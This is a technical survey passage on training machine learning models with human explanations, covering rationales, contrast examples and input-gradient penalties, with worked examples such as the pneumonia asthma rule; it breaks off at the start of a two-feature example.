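# Right for the right reasons: training models on explanations as well as labels

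## Supervising reasons as well as answers

In machine learning, methods for learning from explanations train a model on the reasons for correct answers as well as on the answers. In ordinary supervised learning, people collect examples, label each one, and adjust a model until its outputs match the labels. A photograph might be labelled "cow", a film review "positive", and a patient record "died" or "survived". The label gives the right answer for one input but doesn't show which features of the input should decide it, and in most datasets several different features could be used to predict the label. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, describe such labels as "the minimum possible supervision for learning a task".

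Researchers have tried to give models more than labels, using highlighted words, outlined image regions, corrected explanations and written reasons. They hope the model's reasons will still hold when the data change. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem.

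### A pneumonia model and its asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the results. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is chance.) Another system learned readable if-then rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of dying from pneumonia to patients with a history of asthma.

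Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but the rule described a real pattern in the records. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used such a model to decide admissions might have sent home patients whose survival depended on intensive care.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and chose logistic regression instead. They knew of several repairs for the asthma problem itself, such as deleting the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. Their worry was what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment, for example, and nobody could inspect a network for a pregnancy rule. Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on one of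 the project's datasets, with 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. It had the best AUC of the five models they compared, 0.857, and it contained the asthma pattern, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. (Ross and colleagues, who retell the case, give the prediction target as readmission to hospital. It was death; readmission was the subject of a separate study in the same paper.)

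Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should use the pattern, because it makes the forecast more accurate. A doctor deciding whom to admit should not use it. The records and labels are the same in both cases, so a learning algorithm could not learn which purpose it serves from any amount of further data of the same kind, but a doctor could specify the purpose in a sentence.

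### Why held-out data cannot reveal a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. For example, grass is a shortcut for "cow" if nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution than the training data, as photographs of cows on beaches would. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave a toy example in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. The network could have succeeded by using shape, position or the number of white pixels, and it learned to use position.

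Practitioners normally check a model by setting aside a random part of the data before training and scoring the model on it afterwards. The random split ensures that both parts follow the same distribution, and this is why the check fails here. The held-out stars also sit at the top right or bottom left, so all three rules pass. In symbols, let P be the training distribution and ℓ a loss that measures the error on one example. Held-out data estimate

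R(f; P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Let Q be a distribution in which stars and moons can appear anywhere. A shape rule f and a position rule g can have equal risk under P even when g has far higher risk under Q. A larger held-out set from P gives more precise estimates of R(f; P) and R(g; P) but leaves the risks under Q unknown.

A model that relies on a shortcut can even outscore one that doesn't. Suppose images belong to ten classes, and a coloured patch in the corner indicates the correct class in 95% of them. A model that reads only the patch scores 95% on held-out images, while one that examines the object scores 90%, so anyone who selects models by that score will choose the first. If the patches are then assigned at random, the first model's accuracy drops to 10%, while the second's stays at 90%.

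D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two ways of ending up with such a model. One is a structural conflict, in which the best possible predictor on the training distribution has to use the shortcut. Their examples are the work of Caruana and colleagues and a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information outside the image, so a model that ignores the ink loses accuracy on held-out data. The other is underspecification, in which many predictors do equally well on held-out data and something as arbitrary as the random seed can determine which one training returns.

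In an underspecified problem, an annotator's reasons help choose among models that fit the labels equally well, so held-out accuracy need not suffer. In a structural conflict, following the reasons means fitting the labels less closely, so some loss of held-out accuracy is expected if the method works. In both cases, the method should be judged on OOD data. Ross and colleagues also warn that a validation set with the same misleading features as the training set is a poor guide for tuning how strongly to enforce the reasons.

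### Rationales, attributions and what each describes

A rationale is the reason an annotator gives for a label. Hase and Bansal treat it as the answer to why a data point has its label. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, illustrate the two main forms, highlights and free text, with an item from e-SNLI, a dataset for deciding how two sentences relate. The first sentence describes a blond child, the second gives the child brown hair, and the label is "contradiction". The highlighted words are "blond" and "brown", and the free-text rationale is "The child would not have brown hair if he/she was blond." For images, a rationale is usually a marked region. Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Going Beyond XAI*, give the example of a radiologist who marks the suspicious area of a scan to support a diagnosis.

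A mask is a rationale in array form, with one number for each part of the input. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) marks the relevant parts with a 1. In a positive film review whose rationale is "the greatest family-oriented", those words get a 1 and all other words get a 0. Ross and colleagues mark the irrelevant parts instead, so a 1 might cover a misleading grey square in the corner of a picture. A reader can't tell from the array alone which convention it follows, and a training program that confuses the two will penalise a model for using the right evidence.

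An attribution gives each part of an input a score that estimates how much that part contributed to the model's output. In an example from *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), the attribution for a loan application gives the relative importance of the applicant's job, salary and age. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the attribution for a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) as a = (a₁, …, aₙ), with one real number per token. These numbers can be computed in several ways, and the results may differ. One can delete a token and measure how much the output changes, take the derivative of the output with respect to the input, or calculate what the token adds to many different subsets of the other tokens.

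A rationale comes from a person and concerns how the answer should be reached, while an attribution is calculated from the model and concerns how the output was reached. A mask and an attribution can have the same shape, so a program can compare them number by number.

Such a comparison measures plausibility, which is how well a model's explanation agrees with the one a human would give. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how well the explanation reflects what drove the model's output. If the pneumonia network relied on a patient's asthma to assign a low risk, an attribution that stressed normal temperature and steady breathing would be plausible but unfaithful. A doctor would need to see the attribution with asthma at the top, which would be faithful even though it is medically implausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, worry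 about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, similarly says that datasets with human rationales typically test plausibility, since they record what people expect rather than how the model decides.

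The difference between plausible and faithful explanations matters more once rationales are used in training. Training a model until its attributions match the masks makes its explanations more plausible by construction. Ross and colleagues argue that constraining the explanations should also change the model's behaviour, if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) raises the possibility that the model instead learns to produce plausible explanations while still using the shortcut. Measuring agreement with rationales cannot distinguish between these two outcomes.

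### Three uses of a rationale

If an annotator has outlined the cow in a photograph of a cow on grass, a developer can use the outline as a target for the model's attributions. Training then minimises the usual prediction error plus an explanation penalty, which grows when the attributions disagree with the outline. If the attributions are large on the grass, training shrinks them by changing the model's parameters, while the photograph stays the same. This method normally requires attributions that the training procedure can differentiate, and it assumes that the attributions accurately reflect what the model relies on.

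The developer can also use the outline to change the training inputs, either by cutting out the cow and training on the cutout with the same label, or by removing the cow and training the model to be unsure about what remains. Dembinsky and colleagues describe both methods. Neither uses attributions, so neither depends on attributions being faithful. But the developer must be able to separate the shortcut from the evidence, and an outline can't do that if the shortcut is a colour tint covering the whole picture, including the cow. Developers can also use written reasons to change the training data. Hartmann and Sonntag describe programs that parse a written reason into a logical rule and apply it to unlabelled text, which produces more labelled examples, though somewhat noisy ones.

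Finally, the rationale can be text that the model learns to write before or alongside its answer, or takes as extra input. Text can express more than a mask, which, as Hartmann and Sonntag note, conveys only the importance of parts of the input and cannot convey world knowledge or a causal mechanism. No mask over a patient's record could express the reason "These patients survived because they went to intensive care." But a model that reads reasons also needs them when it makes predictions, and Hase and Bansal warn that human explanations tend to reveal the label, so an apparent gain in accuracy may come from people having done the labelling. When a model learns to write reasons by imitating human ones, Jacovi and Goldberg see plausibility as the dominant property of those reasons, with no guarantee of faithfulness. The same issue arises when reward models, which judge other models' responses,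 write reasons for their verdicts.

These uses overlap in what they can achieve. Hase and Bansal sort the field by statistical role, into explanations as targets, as inputs and as priors (constraints on which parameter values are likely), and they place both explanation penalties and the automatic labelling of extra data among the priors. They illustrate the overlap with a one-parameter regression. A student fits y = θx plus noise of variance σ², starting from a normal prior on θ with, say, mean m and variance τ². The student's most probable value is then

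θ̂ = (Σxᵢyᵢ + mσ²/τ²) / (Σxᵢ² + σ²/τ²).

A teacher can move θ̂ to any value by changing m. The teacher can do the same by adding a copy of the first data point with the right new label, as long as its x is not zero. Hase and Bansal present this only as an illustration, and a proof for neural networks would need much more. But it suggests why the same kind of information has appeared in such different training procedures.

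### Names for the same idea

Several research communities worked on these methods with little reference to one another. Hase and Bansal classify the 2017 method of Ross and colleagues as a prior, while the overview by Teso and colleagues lists it under "debugging". Teso and colleagues trace their own line of work to an email sorter that let users adjust the weight of individual words. Gao and colleagues' survey, first posted in December 2022, lists other names, including "explanation supervision" and "attention supervision". The dates below are approximate starting points, and most of the names are still in use.

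| Name | Period | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator rationales | from 2007 | Text classification; image recognition from 2011 |
| Explanation regularisation | from 2017 | Neural networks for text, images and tabular data |
| Attribution priors | from 2019 | Deep learning on images and biomedical data |
| Explanatory interactive learning (XIL), in which a person corrects the model's predictions or explanations during training | from 2019 | Interactive machine learning |
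| Visual grounding | from 2019 in this sense | Answering questions about images |
| Explanation-guided learning | from 2022 | Surveys and comparisons across vision and language |
| Machine learning from explanations | from 2023 | Image classification with known shortcuts |

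## Highlighted evidence from annotators

Research on annotator rationales began as an attempt to get more out of each labelled example. A label on a long document doesn't show which features of the text justify it, and a learning algorithm with thousands of features to choose from needs many examples to work this out. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) calls this a "credit assignment" problem. An annotator who has just read the document already has a fair idea of which parts matter, so Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to highlight the phrases that supported each label. They then changed the training of a standard classifier to use the highlights.

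They worked with 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, that other researchers had already used to test sentiment classifiers. The guidelines told annotators to highlight the words and phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or to avoid it. Sample rationales included "the romance was enchanting" and "don't go see this movie". Annotators didn't have to mark every such phrase, and they could skim plot summaries. One of the authors annotated 1,800 reviews, marking an average of 8.55 phrases in each. The team kept the other 200 reviews for testing.

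### Contrast documents

A linear support vector machine (SVM) gives each feature a weight, sums an input's weighted features to get a score, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Training keeps the weights small and penalizes each example whose score is not on the correct side of zero by a margin of at least 1.

The features here were 17,744 words and punctuation marks, and the SVM used only whether each one occurred in a review. For every highlighted phrase, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review with only that phrase deleted, which they called a contrast example. A good classifier should be less confident about a contrast example than about the original, because some of the evidence is missing. It need not change its classification, since a very positive review is still positive with one compliment removed.

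Let x be the original review, v the contrast document, w the vector of weights, and y the label, which is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The ordinary SVM constraint is y·w·x ≥ 1 − ξ, where the slack ξ ≥ 0 measures how far the example falls short of the margin. The new constraint is

y·w·(x − v) ≥ μ(1 − ξ),

with its own slack for each contrast document. The number μ sets how far the original should score above the contrast. Training then minimises

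½‖w‖² + C Σξᵢ + C_contrast Σξᵢⱼ,

where the first sum runs over reviews and the second over contrast documents. The developer sets C_contrast lower than C if the highlights are noisier than the labels.

Suppose a positive review scores 1.2, its contrast document scores 1.0, and μ = 0.5. The review satisfies the ordinary constraint with no slack, so in an ordinary SVM it adds no penalty that changing the weights could reduce. But deleting the highlighted phrase lowered the score by only 0.2, and the new constraint requires a drop of 0.5. Solving 0.2 = 0.5(1 − ξ) gives ξ = 0.6, which adds a penalty of 0.6 × C_contrast to the training objective. Training can avoid this penalty by finding weights that rely more on the phrase.

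Dividing both sides of the constraint by μ gives

y·w·(x − v)/μ ≥ 1 − ξ,

which has exactly the form of the ordinary constraint, with (x − v)/μ in place of a review. Zaidan and colleagues could therefore add each (x − v)/μ to the training set as a "pseudoexample" with the label y, and run existing SVM software. In the example above, the pseudo-example scores 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which is 0.6 short of the margin. The one complication is the constant term that an SVM usually adds to every score. It cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the pseudo-examples must leave it out.

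Subtracting v from x removes every word the two documents share, so a pseudo-example is in effect a very short review containing only words from the highlighted phrase. The constraint pushes the weights of those words toward the label and does not directly affect the weights of other words.

### What the highlights added

With 1,600 training reviews, rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. This removed about a third of the errors, though it amounts to about seven more correct answers on 200 test reviews. Each accuracy figure is an average over nine overlapping training sets drawn from the 1,800 annotated reviews. The improvement was statistically significant at every training size tested.

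The team also trained ordinary SVMs on edited versions of the reviews and tested them on intact ones. Deleting the highlighted phrases from the training reviews significantly reduced accuracy, which suggests that the annotator had found much of the usable evidence. Keeping only the highlighted phrases reduced accuracy even more. Treating each phrase as a separate training example recovered some of that loss, but accuracy stayed below that of the ordinary SVM trained on whole reviews. So the unmarked text also contained useful patterns, and the contrast method did best because it learned from the full reviews and used the highlights as an extra hint.

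A fairly small number of rationales gave most of the benefit. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy was 91.7% with rationales for half of them and 92.2% with rationales for all. With 800 reviews, accuracy was 86.9% with no rationales, 89.2% with rationales for half and 89.3% with rationales for all. Training on 800 reviews with rationales gave slightly higher accuracy than training on 1,600 without them.

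All of this is evidence about data efficiency, but only weak evidence about OOD behaviour. The test reviews came from the same newsgroup archive as the training reviews, and the collection's compilers had kept only reviews with a clearly high or low rating. Any shortcut in the training reviews would probably have worked on the test reviews too. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) describes models trained on a different collection of IMDb reviews and tested on this one, and calls the change "a subtle distribution shift". Zaidan and colleagues ran no comparable test.

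The mathematics also gives a reason to doubt that contrast documents would remove a shortcut. Suppose most of the positive reviews ended with the name of the same website. No annotator would highlight the name, so it would appear in both the original and the contrast document and cancel out. Its weight might shrink indirectly, because the highlighted words would contribute more to the classification and an SVM penalizes large weights. But no term in the objective specifically reduces the weight on the name.

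### Time and agreement

Zaidan and colleagues timed two of the paper's authors (AX and AY) and two paid students (A1 and A2) on three tasks, each with a different set of 50 reviews. They only labelled the reviews in one task, labelled them and highlighted evidence in another, and highlighted evidence for labels the team had supplied in the third.

| Annotator | Rationales per review | Minutes per kilobyte, label only | Minutes per kilobyte, label and rationales | Ratio |
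|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5.02 | 0.252 | 0.399 | 1.6 |
| A2 | 10.14 | 0.112 | 0.505 | 4.5 |
| AX | 6.52 | 0.150 | 0.288 | 1.9 |
| AY | 11.36 | 0.422 | 1.01 | 2.4 |

Highlighting rationales roughly doubled the time for three of the four annotators. The exception, A2, was the fastest at labelling alone and marked about ten phrases per review when highlighting. All four were quicker when they labelled and highlighted together than separately, presumably because labelling a review already requires finding some of the evidence.

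If rationales double the annotation time, 800 reviews with rationales take about as long as 1,600 with labels only. Accuracy was 89.3% with the rationales and 88.5% with labels only. Highlighting only half of the 800 would take about three quarters of the time and gave 89.2%. These differences come to fewer than two test reviews, so rationales offer little clear advantage to a team starting from nothing. The case for them is stronger if a team already has many labelled documents, because by 1,600 reviews accuracy was levelling off as labels increased, while rationales still added more than three points.

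Later studies found that rationales took less time to collect. *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016) analysed more than 10,000 judgments in which paid crowd workers decided whether web pages were relevant to search queries, and found that experienced workers needed almost no extra time to give rationales. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) reports the same result in a longer article. For a language-model experiment, *ER-Test* (2022) estimated that 48 hours of work would yield 1,229 labels or 1,556 rationales. Zaidan and colleagues had suggested collecting rationales passively by tracking readers' eyes, and *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) applies a similar idea to images, using the places where annotators happen to click as they select pictures.

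The four annotators agreed more about the labels than about the reasons. Any two of them gave the same label to between 92% and 97% of the reviews. Two rationales counted as a match if they overlapped at all, and the share of one annotator's rationales that another also marked ranged from 39.7% (A1 matching AY's) to 80.1% (AY matching A1's). Much of this variation came from how thorough the annotators were. Occasionally two annotators highlighted the same words as evidence for opposite labels, as with a sentence beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

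*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that extract rationales, used a stricter, word-by-word comparison. It reports a mean agreement of 0.71 between individual annotators and the majority vote on 96 film reviews. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* describes the film-review rationales as less coherent and consistent than a similar set for beer reviews.

A phrase may be unmarked because it is irrelevant or because the annotator stopped looking. The contrast method handles this ambiguity well because it draws no conclusion from unmarked text. Zaidan and colleagues simulated a lazy annotator by keeping a random fraction of the rationales in every review. The results were much the same as when they kept all the rationales in a fraction of the reviews. A method that treats all unmarked text as irrelevant would be more vulnerable to lazy annotators.

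### A model of the annotator

Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, dropped contrast documents and treated the highlights as data to explain. They assumed that an annotator knows, at least roughly, which words matter, and that this knowledge shows in the highlighting, along with personal habits such as marking whole clauses. Let θ be the classifier's weights, φ a description of the annotator's habits, and r the highlights. Training chooses θ and φ to maximise

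Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) + C Σ log p(rᵢ | xᵢ, yᵢ, θ, φ),

less a penalty for large parameters. The first sum rewards the classifier for predicting the labels. The second rewards it for having weights that would lead this annotator to highlight what they actually highlighted. For new reviews, the classifier uses only θ and needs no rationales.

The model of the annotator labels each word as inside or outside a rationale. A word is more likely to be inside if its weight in θ supports the review's label or if its neighbour is inside. The fitted model captured plausible habits, such as ending a highlight at a full stop or the end of a major phrase. In one positive review, the word "succeeds" had a weight of 0.13, which made the odds of highlighting it about seven times those of a word with zero weight.

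Zaidan and Eisner deliberately prevented the annotator model from learning that people tend to highlight particular words such as "great". Learning this would have improved its predictions of the highlights, but could have done so without changing the classifier. With the restriction, the model can account for the frequent highlighting of "great" only by raising the word's weight in θ. They also had to scale down the second sum, with C typically between 1/300 and 1/50, because a hundred reviews contain only a hundred labels but about 74,000 words to mark as inside or outside a highlight. Without this adjustment, the classifier became noticeably less accurate as it got better at predicting highlights.

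With 100 training reviews from each of four annotators, the new method raised accuracy from 70–73% to 74–77%. Contrast documents raised an SVM's accuracy from 70–72% to 72–75% on the same data. On the larger dataset, the new method was more accurate than contrast documents at every training size, though the difference was not significant at three sizes, including the largest. The new method usually worked best with a description of the annotator who had done the highlighting, which is some evidence that annotators differ in style as well as in care.

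### Automatic rationales

Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010), in *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, tested whether the highlights had to come from a person. They kept the contrast method, the film reviews and the test set, but replaced the human highlights with whole sentences chosen by a program. One version of the program used OpinionFinder, an existing tool that finds positive and negative expressions, and another used a hand-built list of about 8,000 words marked as positive, negative or neutral. Both versions kept a sentence only if its sentiment matched the review's label. As a control, the researchers also picked a quarter of the sentences at random.

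The table shows each version's accuracy and how well its rationales matched the human ones. The F-score combines the share of chosen sentences that overlap human rationales with the share of human rationales that the program found.

| Source of rationales | Match with human rationales (F-score) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.56% |
| Random sentences | 27.3% | 90.00% |
| Word list | 52.6% | 91.39% |
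| OpinionFinder | 49.5% | 91.78% |
| Human | – | 91.61% |
| OpinionFinder and human together | – | 92.50% |

OpinionFinder's rationales did as well as the human ones despite matching them only moderately. This suggests that, for sentiment, the contrast method doesn't depend much on the annotator's particular choices, as long as the chosen text leans towards the correct sentiment. The programs still relied on human knowledge from earlier work on the same kind of problem, because people had built the word list and labelled the data behind OpinionFinder. No ready-made list would exist for a question such as how asthma affects a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

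Random sentences gave nearly half the improvement that human rationales gave, although nobody had judged them to be evidence. On product reviews, which had no human rationales, they did about as well as the other automatic methods. For books, accuracy was 80.20% without rationales, 82.05% with random sentences and 82.75% with the word list. Yessenalina and colleagues suspect that product reviews are so short and focused that almost any sentence is a good rationale. They cite estimates that 78% of sentences in product reviews express opinions, against about 25% in film reviews. Even so, if random highlights would also have helped, comparing rationales with no rationales will overstate the value of the annotator's judgement.

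Language models can now do the highlighting. *LIME-LLM* (2026) describes a procedure that chooses prompts by comparing a model's highlights with human ones on a dataset that has both labels and rationales, then applies those prompts to datasets that have only labels. The procedure discards any example for which the model predicts the wrong label. It selects for agreement with people, which Yessenalina and colleagues found to be an imperfect guide to usefulness.

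### From phrases to image regions

Deleting a phrase leaves a readable document, but deleting part of a photograph leaves a hole, and a classifier may react to the hole. Zaidan and Eisner raised this as an objection to contrast examples, since pixels have no natural "absent" value. In 2011 Donahue and Grauman, in *Annotator Rationales for Visual Recognition*, got round it with the image representation of the time. Their classifier received a tally of small local patterns found around the picture and never saw the pixels themselves. An annotator drew a polygon around the region that had most influenced the label, and the program left the patterns inside it out of the tally. The SVM constraint stayed the same. (Neural networks that take pixels as input face the problem again, and researchers have tried several ways of filling the hole.)

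Donahue and Grauman collected 8,055 annotations of indoor and outdoor scenes from 545 crowd workers, who chose the wrong scene type 21.5% of the time, and kept the mistakes. For each of 15 scene types, they trained a classifier to rank images of that type above the rest and measured its average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Rationales gave the best result for 13 types, and the gain over the best alternative was significant for 11, at a lenient threshold of 0.1. Most gains were small. Compared with training on labels only, using rationales raised average precision from 0.120 to 0.140 for kitchens, from 0.424 to 0.451 for coasts, and from 0.1051 to 0.1052 for offices. Training on the outlined regions alone usually did worse than the contrast method, as it had with film reviews.

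Donahue and Grauman also tried a more subjective task, predicting whether users of a rating website had scored a person's photograph as attractive or unattractive. With 100 training images per class, accuracy for photographs of men rose from 54.86% to 60.01% when the researchers drew the regions themselves, but only to 54.92% when 104 crowd workers drew them. They think one person's taste may have been more consistent and so easier to learn. Training on just 25 images per class with the researchers' rationales gave 55.40%, slightly better than 100 images without rationales. It would also take less time, since they estimate that adding rationales less than quadruples the annotation time per image. With the crowd workers' rationales, however, 25 images per class gave only 53.73%. For photographs of women, the gains were small or absent.

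A second kind of rationale used attributes instead of regions, so annotators could give reasons that have no location in the image. If an annotator said that a person's smile was the reason for the label, the program made a contrast example by lowering the "smiling" score in the image's description. A single list of seven attributes, applied to every training image, raised accuracy from 64.60% to 68.14% for men and from 51.74% to 55.65% for women, with only 15 training images per class.

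### Neural text classifiers

The first neural text classifier to use rationales came from Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*. A convolutional neural network (CNN) for text slides small filters along the words and so learns to respond to short phrases. Zhang and colleagues trained one in two stages. In the first, it learned to sort sentences into positive rationales, negative rationales and neutral sentences, using the human highlights. In the second, it classified whole documents, representing each as a weighted sum of its sentences:

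x_doc = Σⱼ xⱼ · max(p_pos,ⱼ, p_neg,ⱼ).

Here xⱼ is the network's vector for sentence j, and the two probabilities are its estimates that the sentence is a positive or a negative rationale. Sentences that look more like evidence count for more. New documents don't need highlights, because the network predicts where they would be.

On the 1,800 annotated film reviews, with training and test reviews again from one collection, the method reached 90.43% accuracy, compared with 85.59% for a plain CNN and 88.89% for the team's own version of the contrast SVM. Some of the gain over the plain CNN came from splitting documents into sentences, since an unweighted sum of sentence vectors reached 87.14%. A network that used attention, learning its sentence weights from the labels alone, did slightly worse, at 86.69%. Weighting sentences therefore improved accuracy here only when people had supplied evidence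 for the weights.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on four sets of medical articles, using it to judge whether a clinical trial was at risk of a particular kind of bias. The articles averaged about 300 sentences, and most contained no marked rationale. The method was the most accurate on all four sets. It scored 77.42% on whether patients had been assigned to treatments at random, against 72.50% for a plain CNN and 76.15% for an SVM that was built for these datasets and also used rationales. Its lead over that SVM was only 0.14 points on whether participants and staff knew who was receiving which treatment.

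The network can also display its highest-weighted sentences as an explanation, and Zhang and colleagues argue that, by construction, these sentences influenced the result most. But a sentence's influence also depends on its vector, so one with a high weight could still contribute little to the final score. In a follow-up, *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), crowd workers judged that a network's explanations supported its decisions better when it had been trained on rationales. The workers found these explanations more plausible, but had no way to check whether they were faithful to how the network made its decisions.

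These early gains did not carry over easily to later language models. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) write in *What to Learn, and How* that learning from rationales "has proven elusive in practice". They found that training a model to reproduce human highlights as accurately as possible does not necessarily improve its predictions the most, and that only some human rationales contain enough information to predict the label.

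## Penalties on input gradients

A penalty on input gradients acts directly on a shortcut, whereas contrast documents raise the weight of highlighted evidence without directly lowering the shortcut's weight. The annotator marks features that should not matter, and training makes the model less sensitive to them. An input gradient is the derivative of a model's output with respect to its input. It has one number for each feature, such as a pixel, word or measurement, and a number far from zero means that a small change in that feature would noticeably change the output.

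In 2017 Ross and colleagues turned this idea into a general method for training neural networks. Researchers had been training networks on the networks' derivatives since the early 1990s, but without asking a person to mark the irrelevant features of each example.

### Training on slopes in the 1990s

Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, reasoned that a network should generalise better if small changes in an input leave its output unchanged. They added a term to the training error that grows with the network's sensitivity to its inputs. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give a modern version, which for one example is

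E + λ Σ_d (∂E/∂x_d)².

Here E is the usual error, x_d is the value of feature d, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Backpropagation, the standard way of training a network, works backwards through the layers to find how the error depends on each weight. Double backpropagation uses one backward pass to find the input gradient and another to find how that gradient depends on the weights.

Drucker and Le Cun reported significant improvements on several test sets, especially for network designs that already performed well. But their penalty shrinks every input gradient, whatever the feature means. On the pneumonia records, it would make a network less sensitive to both asthma and genuine warning signs.

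*Tangent Prop* (Simard, Victorri and colleagues, 1991) had given the developer more control by training the network's derivatives along distortions the developer chose. These could be small shifts, rotations or changes of size, which should not alter the output of a program that recognises handwritten characters.

Explanation-based neural network learning obtained its target slopes from networks trained earlier. Mitchell and Thrun, in *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control*, tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting the walls or an obstacle. They first trained five networks, one for each action, to predict the action's effect. After each run, the program used these networks to reconstruct the run step by step, and this reconstruction was the "explanation". It then applied the chain rule to the reconstruction to estimate how the final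 reward depended on each feature of the earlier states, such as the distance to the obstacle. Finally, it used the observed rewards and these slopes as targets to fit the function that guides the robot.

A wrong explanation gives wrong slopes, so Mitchell and Thrun weighted the slopes by how well the networks had predicted the run. If the predictions for the next three steps had accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the slope would get a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65. They compared nine sets of action networks, trained on between 5 and 8,192 examples per network. The method learned faster than one that used rewards alone, but its advantage shrank gradually as the action networks got worse, until the two performed about equally. *Integrating Inductive Neural Network Learning and Explanation-Based Learning* (Thrun and Mitchell, 1993) also reports that it needed significantly fewer training examples.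 The 2017 penalty has no comparable safeguard against a bad explanation, because the developer fixes in advance how strongly it applies the annotator's marks.

### Right answers and right reasons

Suppose there are N examples, each with D features, and K classes. The loss of Ross and colleagues is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The loss has three terms, labelled "right answers", "right reasons" and "regular". The "right answers" term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The model gives class k a probability ŷₙₖ for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the term is small when correct classes get high probabilities. The "regular" term slightly shrinks all the model's parameters θ, as in much ordinary training.

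The "right reasons" term is the explanation penalty. A is a mask in which 1 marks an irrelevant feature. The derivative measures how much feature d affects the log probabilities, summed over the classes. Multiplying by A_nd removes features the annotator didn't mark from the penalty, and squaring penalizes large gradients in either direction.

Each example has its own row in the mask, because a pixel that shows grass in one photograph may show a cow in the next. An example that nobody has annotated gets a row of zeros and contributes only its label. A mask of all zeros gives the ordinary loss, while a mask of all ones makes the penalty shrink every input gradient, much as Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation does. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) shows that, with the all-ones mask, replacing the sum over classes with the log probability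 of the labelled class gives almost exactly their method.

A developer could instead train the model to have large gradients on the relevant features. Ross and colleagues decided against this for two reasons. First, nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant feature is zero. Second, a good model may have small gradients even on relevant features. In a logistic model, the derivative of the probability p with respect to a feature of weight w is p(1 − p)w. With a weight of 2, this is 0.5 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.02 when p = 0.99. Requiring a large gradient there would penalize the model for being confident, even if it were confident for the right reason.

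They also considered deleting the marked features, but human marks can be imprecise, and a penalty still lets the model use a marked feature if the labels strongly support it. A penalty also avoids the need to choose replacement values for deleted pixels.

Speed was another reason to use gradients. The best-known alternative, LIME, perturbs the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. On a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds to explain one image of a handwritten digit, while computing an input gradient took 0.000045 seconds. Explaining 60,000 images once would therefore take about 26 hours with LIME and less than 3 seconds with gradients, and training repeats the calculation on every pass through the data.

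The penalty still makes training slower, because it needs the second backward pass. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) describes an approximation for the version that shrinks all gradients. The method finds the direction of the input gradient, holds that direction fixed, and estimates the slope along it with a finite difference. This takes two ordinary backward passes and was considerably faster on large networks.

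### A two-feature example

Take a logistic model with one relevant feature x₁ and one decoy x₂, and let p be the probability it gives the positive class:
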